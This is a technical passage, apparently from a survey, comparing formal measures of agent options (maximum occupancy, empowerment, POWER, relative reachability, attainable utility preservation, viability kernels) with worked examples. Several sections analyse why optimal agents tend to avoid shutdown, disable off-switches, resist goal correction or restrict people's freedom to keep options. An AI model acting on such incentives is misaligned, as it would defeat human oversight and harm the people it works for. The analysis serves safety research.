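They derive the logarithm from four conditions on C(p), the gain from a transition of probability p. The gain must depend only on p, be larger when p is smaller, and have a continuous derivative. Lastly, the expected gain from two steps taken as a single path must equal the expected gain from the first step plus that from the second. Two certain steps make one certain path, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), and therefore C(1) = 0. If a step of probability t leads to n equally likely results, the last condition requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). With a continuous derivative, this leaves only C(p) = −k log p, for some positive k.

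For example, a step with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 makes a path with probability 1/8. The logarithmic measure, −log₂ p, gives 1 + 2 = 3 bits for the separate steps and also 3 bits for the path. Another measure, such as 1/p − 1, gives 1 + 3 = 4 for the separate steps but 7 for the path.

The proof supports the principle only when actions and their results have equal weight (α = β), because it treats an action and its result as one event, with probability π(a|s) × p(s′|s,a). Letting α and β differ is a further choice by the modeller, and most of the experiments set β = 0.

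### Solving for the best policy

Because the gains add up over time, the value of a state is the entropy gained on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This is a Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation of reinforcement learning. To find the best policy, first score each action by

Q(s,a) = β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′),

where V* is the value under the best policy. Then

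V*(s) = α log₂ Σₐ 2^(Q(s,a)/α),

and the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to 2^(Q(s,a)/α). Only the ratio β/α affects this policy, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note, since multiplying both weights by the same number just rescales the values.

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent finds it by value iteration. It starts with a value of zero for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side to get better estimates, and repeats. Entropy is never negative, so the estimates can only rise, and discounting keeps them bounded. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that any other starting guess leads to the same values.

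Death is worth zero, as it is under empowerment, because a dead agent has only one action. A MOP agent therefore tends to avoid death, but its policy gives every available action a nonzero probability. Suppose α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and one action is fatal while the other leads to a state worth ten bits. The weights are 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁹ = 512, so the agent chooses the fatal action with probability 1/513. If the other state is worth hundreds of bits, this probability is negligible.

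### The doors under MOP

All thirteen rooms are absorbing, so once the agent goes through a door, only its next step counts. In the Hall, it chooses among four actions with equal probability, which gives two bits of action entropy, and each action's result is deterministic. The Lottery has the same two bits of action entropy, plus three bits from the die. The Corridor has zero entropy because nothing there is uncertain.

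| Door | Empowerment | MOP | MOP with α = β = 1 | MOP with α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 | 2α | 2 | 2 |
| Lottery | 0 | 2α + 3β | 5 | 2 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lottery beats the Hall for any positive β, and they tie when β = 0. The agent still sometimes takes a worse door. With α = β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it chooses the Lottery 83% of the time, the Hall 13% and the Corridor 4%.

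Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β would approximate empowerment. With α = 1 and β = −1, the Hall scores 2, the Corridor 0 and the Lottery −1. The Hall ranks first, as it does under empowerment, but the Lottery now ranks below the Corridor.

With β = 0, MOP has the same weakness as a simple count of actions, because its recommendations depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Putting 1,024 disconnected switches in the Corridor would raise its MOP score to 10α, well above the Hall's. The Corridor's empowerment would still be zero.

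Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show how much the list of available actions matters by comparing MOP with a common alternative, which rewards the agent for staying close to a default policy that picks each available action equally often. The alternative subtracts log₂ of the number of available actions from the action entropy, so with no other reward, a state with nine actions is worth no more than death, which has one. In their grid, an agent with this objective wandered at random and soon died.

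### Four rooms, a cat and a pole

In the first experiment, an agent with nine possible moves lived in four connected rooms, each five squares by five, with food in the far corners. It lost one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100, and died at zero. The MOP agent had α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. When each visit to food gave it ten units, it spread its time across all four rooms over 50,000 steps. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation. A random walker died before it had explored much of the arena.

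Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mainly compared the MOP agent with one rewarded for staying alive, with a tiny extra reward for food. To make the second agent's behaviour more varied, they had it act at random on 45% of steps, the highest rate at which it survived as long as the MOP agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. But it was as likely to act at random when starving as when full, whereas the MOP agent could reserve varied behaviour for when it was safe. The experiment therefore shows that the MOP agent has an advantage over one crude way of adding variety.

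In the second experiment, the agent was a mouse with a small home that a cat could not enter. The only food was outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. The MOP mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and reached the food while the cat was still behind. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for survival did the same, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The simulated cat did not learn from experience, but a cat that did could presumably exploit such a regular habit.

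In the cart-pole task, the agent died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The reward agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the MOP agent constantly swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The MOP agent could choose among five forces in every living state, so no living state offered more immediate action entropy than another. States differed in value only because of the danger of dying, and the agent varied its movements as much as that danger allowed.

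The largest test used a simulated four-legged robot. The problem was too big for exact value iteration, so a neural network estimated the values. With no reward, the robot learned to stay on its feet and walk, and sometimes it jumped or spun. Robots rewarded for survival mostly stayed near where they started. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added energy and a food source, the MOP robot walked straight to the food and then began to roam. It also reached the food faster than the reward robots. One of the five reward robots often failed to reach the food, and the researchers left that robot out of the analysis.

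Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that MOP with β = 0 is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. They add the claim that an agent can look purposeful without any reward, and support it by varying how much energy the agent can store. An agent with a small store eats often because it must, while one with a large store mostly ignores food.

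### When randomness attracts

A positive β gives the agent a reason to seek out noise. It will favour a random transition when β times the extra entropy exceeds γ times the expected loss of future value.

For example, suppose that α = 1, β = 0.3, and a living agent can always choose freely among nine moves. One move has nine equally likely results, which adds 0.3 × 3.17 = 0.95 bits of value, but also a 1% risk of death. With γ = 0.9, the agent's future is worth about 32 bits, so the risk lowers the move's expected value by about 0.3 bits and the move is still attractive. With γ = 0.99, the future is worth about 317 bits and the risk lowers the expected value by about 3.1 bits, so the agent avoids the move.

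Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found this pattern when they made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every move there led to a random neighbouring square. The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as γ increased, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to reaching food reliably.

Noise can also shorten the agent's life. In one version of the cart-pole task, the agent's forces sometimes failed on the right half of the track. With β = 0, the agent spent less time there as failures became more common. With β = 1, it spent the most time there when the failure rate was intermediate, which makes sense because a force that always fails is as predictable as one that never does. Its life expectancy fell significantly in some settings.

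The robot experiment shows that entropy also does not depend on how much the random results differ. On one side of the arena, noise moved each sensed quantity up or down by a fixed percentage. The agent's bonus was the same whether that percentage was 1% or 7%, since there were two equally likely results either way. The agent had a reason to avoid the larger noise only because it made falling more likely.

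The altruism that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report has the same source. Their agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. The pet moved at random, so it was another source of noise for the agent. A pet that always walked to the same corner would add no entropy, and the agent would have little reason to let it out.

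### Comparison with empowerment and free energy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran empowerment agents in the grid and the cart-pole task. With a horizon of five steps, the grid agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The cart-pole agent kept its pole upright, where it had the most control. Once an empowerment agent has found the highest score within reach, it gains little by varying its behaviour.

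The third competitor came from active inference, a theory of the brain in which an agent acts to bring about the states it expects or prefers. The agent chooses actions that minimise its expected free energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that its best policy is deterministic, except when actions tie. In a deterministic world, an active inference agent that prefers all living states equally behaves just like an agent rewarded for survival.

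MOP produced the most varied behaviour, as expected, since it was the only objective that directly rewarded varied actions. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, adds that the comparison put active inference at a disadvantage, because its drive to reduce uncertainty was of no use to agents that could see everything. He also argues that a fuller version of the theory includes the entropy of the policy, which would keep the agent from settling on a single plan.

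### Why entropy needs a constraint

Kiefer's main argument is that maximising entropy cannot produce purposeful behaviour without some constraint, and that MOP has a hidden one. MOP agents look for food because death is an absorbing state with no entropy. But when a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and physical entropy rises. An agent that valued entropy of every kind should therefore find death attractive. MOP agents avoid death only because the modeller has divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment without them.

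For example, suppose a living agent has nine free moves, worth 3.17 bits per step, and a dead one drifts at random among 1,024 arrangements of its remains. With α = β = 1, death is worth ten bits per step, so the agent prefers it. With β = 0, death is worth nothing because the dead agent has no choices to make.

So the argument is strongest against versions of MOP with a substantial β. Setting β = 0 avoids the preference for decay, but only because the modeller has stipulated that dying removes actions. Kiefer seems right that this stipulation makes the agent favour survival. The stipulation is reasonable for an animal, but what should count as death is much less clear for a company or a piece of software.

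### Hidden states

The experiments above assume that the agent knows the state of the world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* replaces the hidden part of the state with the agent's belief about it. The value V*(s,b) then depends on what the agent sees (s) and the probabilities it gives to what it cannot see (b). The equations keep the same form, but the expected future value now also averages over the beliefs the agent might have next.

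The test was a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. On each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. After leaving a full source, the agent would believe it was full with probability 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three, approaching one half. Rounding beliefs to the nearest tenth would make the problem finite, but the simulation did slightly better by interpolating between tenths.

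The MOP agent, with β = 0, could store 30 units of energy. With more than about 15 units, it roamed widely and often switched between the two food sources, and with less, it headed for food. The active inference agent usually stayed near one source, where it could eat and check whether there was food. An inverse temperature setting controlled how strictly it followed its preferences. As this setting rose from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer, but the entropy of the squares it visited fell from about 3.9 bits to 1.0. At the setting where the two agents acted about equally randomly and lived about equally long, the MOP agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

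An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but its horizon was five steps and the other source was eight steps away. A ten-step horizon would have let it take both into account, but it would have had to go through almost ten million action sequences for each state.

Stricter active inference agents outlived the MOP agent by leaving most of the grid unvisited. A designer who cares only about survival would choose one of them, at least in a world where a single food source is enough and never permanently disappears.

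## The ability to pursue many possible goals

Empowerment and path entropy score a state without reference to the agent's possible goals, whereas POWER takes them into account. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person this ability, and physical restraint takes it away. In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function R, and the optimal value V*_R(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with that goal can expect from state s. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures how well placed an agent in that state is to pursue a range of possible goals.

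### Scoring the doors

The definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a modeller draws a reward for each of the thirteen rooms, independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and gives every other state zero. An agent that enters a room with reward r on its next step collects γr/(1 − γ) in total, and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ gives r. In the Hall, the agent chooses the best of four rooms. The expected maximum of k uniform draws is k/(k + 1), so the Hall's POWER is 4/5. In the Lottery, the agent can expect only the average reward of eight rooms. The mean of that average over reward functions is 1/2, so the Lottery's POWER is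 1/2. The Corridor has one room, so its POWER is also 1/2.

| Door | Empowerment | MOP (α = β = 1) | POWER | How often it is the best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 76% |
| Lottery | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 19% |

The last column gives the share of reward functions for which each door is the best choice from the starting point. The Corridor is the best choice about four times as often as the Lottery, although the two have equal POWER. The average value of eight rooms is rarely above 0.7, while a single room can easily be worth 0.95. So a state's POWER does not determine how often agents will choose it.

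Turner and colleagues also prove, with an example, that most agents don't always choose the option with more POWER. An agent can take a longer route to a junction that gives access to three final states, or a shorter route to a junction that gives access to only two of them. The first junction has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But two times in three, the best final state is accessible from both junctions and the agent reaches it sooner through the second, so most agents go there.

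Noise reduces POWER less than it reduces empowerment. In the noisy version of the Hall, where each action succeeds 70% of the time, POWER falls from 0.80 to 0.68, while empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.64 bits. Extra options also raise POWER less. Doubling the Hall's rooms from four to eight adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.80 to 0.89.

The modeller must choose the distribution of goals, and the ranking by POWER depends on that choice. For example, if only the Corridor's room can ever carry a reward, the Corridor has the most POWER.

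### Where empowerment misjudges control

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER handles some cases better than empowerment. In the first, empowerment doesn't converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a waiter has to return to the kitchen after each visit to one of two tables. If he starts in the kitchen, he can choose which table he is at after any odd number of steps, but he will always be in the kitchen after an even number. His empowerment is therefore one bit for every odd horizon and zero for every even one. POWER, which discounts the future smoothly, does converge as γ approaches 1.

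The second case concerns choices along the way. A traveller picks one of two towns for lunch and then goes on to one of two hotels, where she stays. In the first region, each town has a road to only one hotel, a different one for each town, while in the second, each town has roads to both. She has two possible locations after each step in either region, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon. But only the second region guarantees that she can have both the lunch and the hotel she prefers. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first region and 0.67 in the second.

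These cases count against the usual definition of empowerment more than against the idea behind it. Turner and colleagues accept that one could fix the measure by considering the information that actions carry about the whole path instead of the final state.

One problem with POWER is that it assumes the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. Suppose that one vault has two buttons leading to different rooms, while another has an enormous keypad on which two secret codes open special rooms and every other code opens the same ordinary room. With uniform rewards, the first vault has POWER 2/3 and the second has 3/4. An agent that cannot find the codes is better off in the first vault, because in the second it will almost certainly reach the ordinary room, which has an expected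 reward of 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows.

### Why most goals favour the larger branch

Excluding the Lottery, the other two doors lead to five rooms. Five different rewards, one per room, can be arranged in 120 ways. The highest reward is in the Corridor's room in 24 of these arrangements and in one of the Hall's rooms in the other 96.

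Turner and colleagues generalise this by swapping rewards. If a reward function favours the Corridor, exchanging the reward of the Corridor's room with that of one chosen room in the Hall produces a function that favours the Hall. Different starting functions always give different results, so at least as many functions favour the Hall as favour the Corridor. In their theorems, "most" means that at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

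The argument requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling the states turns every path in the smaller branch into a path in the larger. The Lottery doesn't contain a copy of the Corridor, since no relabelling turns one chance in eight into a certainty. When agents discount the future, the timing of the paths must match too, which is hard to satisfy. Timing matters much less for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states or cycles where they end up affect that average.

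Turner and colleagues apply this second version to *Pac-Man*. If a nearby ghost catches Pac-Man, the game goes to one final screen, while escaping keeps thousands of other endings available. Most reward functions therefore favour escape, even though few resemble the game's score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that people can shut down. If shutdown is a single state with no exit and the agent could otherwise reach many others, most reward functions give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

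The count is not the probability that a real agent will behave this way. Designers choose reward functions for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is relevant, though they think it may be hard to choose a reward function that creates no bad incentive. The theorems also assume a finite, fully observed world and perfect optimisation. A modeller can even reverse the count by dividing shutdown into many harmless states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland.

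Tarsney identifies a stronger relation between branches, in which one branch lets the agent shift any probabilities the other branch offers in whichever direction it prefers. Any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will then choose the first branch, and will accept at least a small loss to do so. But real choices rarely meet this condition, and a branch with more options is not always favoured by more goals. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The lower branch contains a copy of the upper one with A and B swapped, plus an additional option. However, C is equally likely everywhere, so agents that prefer A to B go up, agents that prefer B to A go down, and neither branch is favoured by more goals.

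### The vase

Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because the vase can still be broken later but can't be restored once broken. Critics have questioned whether this means that most agents would leave the vase alone.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten squares, and a state consists only of the robot's position and whether the vase is intact. There are then ten intact states and ten broken ones, and a robot that has not yet broken the vase can reach all twenty. If the robot cares only about its final state, a broken state is best for half of all possible goals. The robot loses nothing by waiting, but under those goals it will still eventually break the vase.

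Now suppose the model also distinguishes a thousand arrangements of the pieces. There are still ten intact states but 10,000 broken ones, so about 99.9% of goals favour a broken vase. If the robot discounts the future, it also has a reason to break the vase soon. The vase no longer illustrates the theorem, because the intact branch doesn't contain a separate copy of the broken branch, which is much larger.

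Both sides are right about different claims. Breaking the vase removes options, and under certain symmetries most goals favour delay. But an agent that keeps an option open may still use it later, and counting all goals equally can favour destruction when there are more ways for a thing to be broken than whole.

### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the counting argument to other decision rules. Let p(A|θ) be the probability that a rule selects an outcome in set A when its settings are θ, which might be a reward function. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ reverses its preference whenever it favours A:

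if p(A|θ) > p(B|θ), then p(B|φθ) > p(A|φθ).

Suppose n permutations each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many of the permuted settings favour B as favour A. For example, suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost is best in two of the six orders, and a fruit is best in the other four.

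The rule need not be sensible. An agent that always heads for the room with the lowest reward will still choose the Hall over the Corridor in 96 of the 120 cases. An agent that picks a destination at random will choose the Hall four times in five. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish picking a random destination from acting at random at every step, just as driving to a random address differs from turning the steering wheel at random. A rule that always chooses the Corridor is not retargetable. The generality of the result suggests that the tendency comes from the number of outcomes behind each door and requires no drive for power.

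Turner and Tadepalli then ask which learning algorithms are retargetable, using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with deadly traps. The learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so moving rewards to other rooms could not change where it went. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can find those rewards, so changing them can change its destination. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that stronger algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and hence more likely to produce agents that seek power.

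The speculation is plausible for algorithms that people can direct at almost any task. But it concerns what would happen across most settings, and developers do not pick settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli say the result is no cause for concern if the agent's goals agree with human interests or if its decisions are not retargetable.

### Would an uncertain agent protect everyone's options?

Some writers on AI draw a more hopeful conclusion, which we can call the optionality thesis. They argue that an advanced agent should avoid closing off futures because it cannot foresee which resources and abilities it will need, and might even revise its goals. They say it should also keep options open for other agents, including people, because they produce ideas it could not produce alone, and that it should use coercion only as a last resort. If this were right, a machine could have good reason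 to leave people free even if nobody had managed to specify human values for it.

The thesis begins with uncertainty, but an agent can be unsure about the world and quite sure about its goal. Tarsney explains that such an agent would normally try to keep that goal, because if it wants more paperclips and later comes to want fewer, there will probably be fewer paperclips. It therefore has a reason to close off the futures in which somebody corrects it. Only an agent that thinks its present goal may be mistaken has a reason to keep those futures open, and a designer would have to build that attitude in.

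Uncertainty about the world makes options valuable, but not every option is worth keeping. With uniform rewards, a fifth room raises the expected best reward from 0.80 to 0.83. An agent that would lose 0.05 in reward by keeping the fifth room open should let it go. The value of an option also falls as the agent learns what it needs, so the motive to keep options open may weaken as agents become more capable. The distant future may remain unpredictable even for a very capable agent, which would preserve the motive, but an agent that discounts heavily will give that future little weight.

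The step from the agent's own options to other people's is the weakest. To the agent, another person is part of the environment and can add to its options or take them away. Suppose an agent can choose among four rooms, and a free person would open two more but might first switch the agent off, leaving it in a single state. If the reward for each room and for being off is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the best option it has, it expects a reward of 4/5 when the person is not free. When the person is free, it expects 6/7 if it stays on and 1/2 if it is switched off. The agent therefore gains from leaving the person free only if the probability of being switched off is below 16%.

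Even below that threshold, the agent has reason to preserve only what is useful to it. If it could lock the person up and still get the two extra rooms, it would have its six rooms and no risk of shutdown. An agent that needs people's ideas has a reason to keep them alive and inventive, but it could still take away many of their choices. This gap is easy to miss because the thesis switches from the agent's own options to "overall" options, a total that includes everyone's. An agent concerned with its own future has no general reason to maximise that total.

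It also does not follow that such an agent would always disempower people. Gallow points out that people can be a source of options, which applies wherever they help the agent more than they threaten it. Turner, Smith and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when POWER-seeking would disempower other agents. Designers who want a machine to protect people's ability to pursue their own goals (individual power) have good reason to put that ability directly into its objective.

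### Charging the agent for lost options

A penalty for lost options, like the one that kept the soda-can robot from forcing a lock, requires no assumption that the agent will value those options for itself. Relative reachability, the penalty proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, starts from how easily the agent could get from state x to state y:

R(x;y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N],

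where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

d(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′;y) − R(s;y), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. The agent receives its task reward minus β times d.

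In the earlier example, a robot moves among ten squares, and a vase is either intact or broken. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all twenty states, and afterwards it can reach only ten. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is therefore β × 10/20 = 0.5β. If a short cut through the vase is worth 1 more than going round it, the robot will go round whenever β is above 2.

A penalty on lost empowerment would miss some damage. If an agent destroys one thing and gains access to another, the number of reachable states and the agent's empowerment can both stay the same. A relative reachability penalty still counts each state that has become harder to reach.

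Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, extends the idea from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, besides its main reward R. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could get under Rᵢ if it took action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

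scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s,∅), and

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a)/scale(s).

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and there are two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 on every step that ends with the vase intact, and the other gives 1 on every step that ends with the robot at a window two moves away. If the robot waits for a step, the values of the two goals are 10 and 8.1. If it moves towards the window and breaks the vase on the way, they are 0 and 9. The penalty is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 and the scale is 18.1, so with λ = 0.67 the move reduces the robot's reward by about 0.40. If the robot would otherwise gain 0.3 from the move, it leaves the vase alone. With λ = 0.4, the reduction is 0.24 and the robot breaks the vase.

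Moving towards the window without touching the vase also receives a small penalty, about 0.03 at λ = 0.67, because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses.

### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties compare the agent's situation to a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so if the agent must keep the starting state reachable, it gains by taking the dish away before the diner can eat.

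A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the diner but creates another problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the baseline on every step that the vase remains whole. It can avoid these penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

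Turner and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no further penalty. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the agent isn't penalized for the break, because by then it would happen even if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the agent can simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and doing nothing, then compare the results.

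The penalty for disabling an off-switch can depend heavily on whether the comparison assumes continued inaction. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward would disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, inaction leads to shutdown and the penalty becomes very large.

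AUP penalizes gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, because of the off-switch. Avoiding shutdown increases this ability for almost any goal, so penalizing only losses would not discourage it. But penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

The stepwise inaction baseline works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash as soon as it stopped steering, the baseline already includes a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as extra damage. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to define a suitable default for every task.

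### Results in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested these designs in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. The auxiliary rewards were random, and the agents had no information about which side effects to avoid.

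| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
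| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The relative reachability agent used the never-acted baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals.

Tests in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* support the stepwise baseline. Agents using it with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided removing the sushi, returning the vase to the belt and pushing a box into a corner. A simpler penalty, based on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed the box test. This penalty reached its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases was penalized no more than breaking one. Agents using the starting-state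 baseline left the off-switch alone in these tests but not in Turner and colleagues' test, so implementation details can evidently determine such results.

As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented the side effect in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes together with the ability to pursue others. If so, a designer may be able to protect an important goal without knowing what it is. But the crate test takes place in a tiny grid, where random rewards can cover much of what could matter, and a small random set might give almost no weight to a particular vase in a larger world.

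λ also had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

The planning agents also had perfect models of their worlds. The version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it could not simulate the delayed effect. Exact relative reachability is even harder to scale because it compares every pair of states, which means a million ordered pairs in a world with a thousand states. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, but learning even one can be difficult in a complex environment.

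*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty like AUP's to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary values with overseers' scores and adjusts λ during use. This avoids calculating what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary goal, but the penalty protects future options only to the extent that the overseers' scores reflect them.

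## Viability: staying where failure can still be avoided

A designer who penalizes an agent for losing options must decide how much each loss matters. Under viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, the designer only has to specify which states count as failure. A state is acceptable if the agent can still avoid failure forever, no matter how many other options it has lost.

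*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines viability for a world in which every action has one certain result. The failure set contains the states to avoid, such as those in which a walking robot has fallen over. The viability kernel is the largest set of states outside the failure set in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the kernel. The viable set contains every pair of a state in the kernel and an action that keeps the agent in the kernel.

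### Trimming

The definition of the kernel refers to itself, so we can't check one state without considering the others. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, solve this by starting with too many states and removing those that don't belong. An example adapted from Heim and colleagues is a spaceship hovering over a planet, where gravity is stronger near the ground. The table gives the height that each action leads to.

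| Height now | Fall | Half thrust | Full thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Crash | Crash | 1 |
| 1 | Crash | Crash | Crash |

We first delete every action that leads straight to a crash. Height 1 then has no actions left, so we delete it too, along with the actions that lead to it, which are falling from height 3 and full thrust at height 2. That leaves height 2 with no actions, so we delete it and half thrust at height 3, which leads to it. Height 3 still has full thrust. Every remaining action leads to height 3 or 4, so the trimming stops. These two heights are the kernel, and the viable set has four pairs: all three actions at height 4, and full thrust at height 3.

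At height 2 the ship has not crashed, and its pilot can avoid crashing on the next step, but it will crash on the step after that whatever the pilot does. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the set of such states the inevitable failure set in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of how self-driving cars prepare for trouble. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid the wall by braking.

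### How many viable actions are left

A state needs only one viable action to belong to the kernel. Heim and colleagues measure the safety of a state s by Λ(s), the number of viable actions in it, or their volume if actions are continuous. In the spaceship example, Λ is 3 at height 4, 1 at height 3 and 0 below that. Heim and colleagues also score each action by the Λ of the state it leads to, so at height 4, falling scores 1 and hovering scores 3. Both actions are viable, but after falling, the pilot has only one action that can still avoid failure.

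Heim and colleagues add that an agent whose safety measure is above some level can keep it there indefinitely, but this does not follow from the definition. Suppose state A has three viable actions that all lead to B, where the only viable action is to stay put. The measure is 3 in A but drops to 1 on the next step, whichever viable action the agent takes. A designer who wants to guarantee a minimum has to treat every state below it as a failure and trim again.

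Two machines can have the same viability kernel but different numbers of viable actions. Heim and Spröwitz compared two simulated running legs, one a straight spring and the other jointed with a springy knee. The only action was the angle of the leg at landing, chosen once per stride. Both legs had the same kernel, but the jointed leg had 36% more viable pairs of states and actions. A suitable policy could keep the straight leg running despite errors of up to 10.75 degrees in the landing angle, and the jointed leg despite errors of up to 20 degrees.

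Trimming requires a model of what each action does, so Heim and colleagues also estimate the safety measure by trial and error. An action that fails gets a score of zero, and any other action gets the current estimate for the state it leads to. The zeros gradually spread back from failures to the states where failure can no longer be avoided. In simulations of a spaceship and a running robot, about 8% of the trials ended in failure. They recommend the method only where failures are costly but not critical.

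### Pits behind the doors

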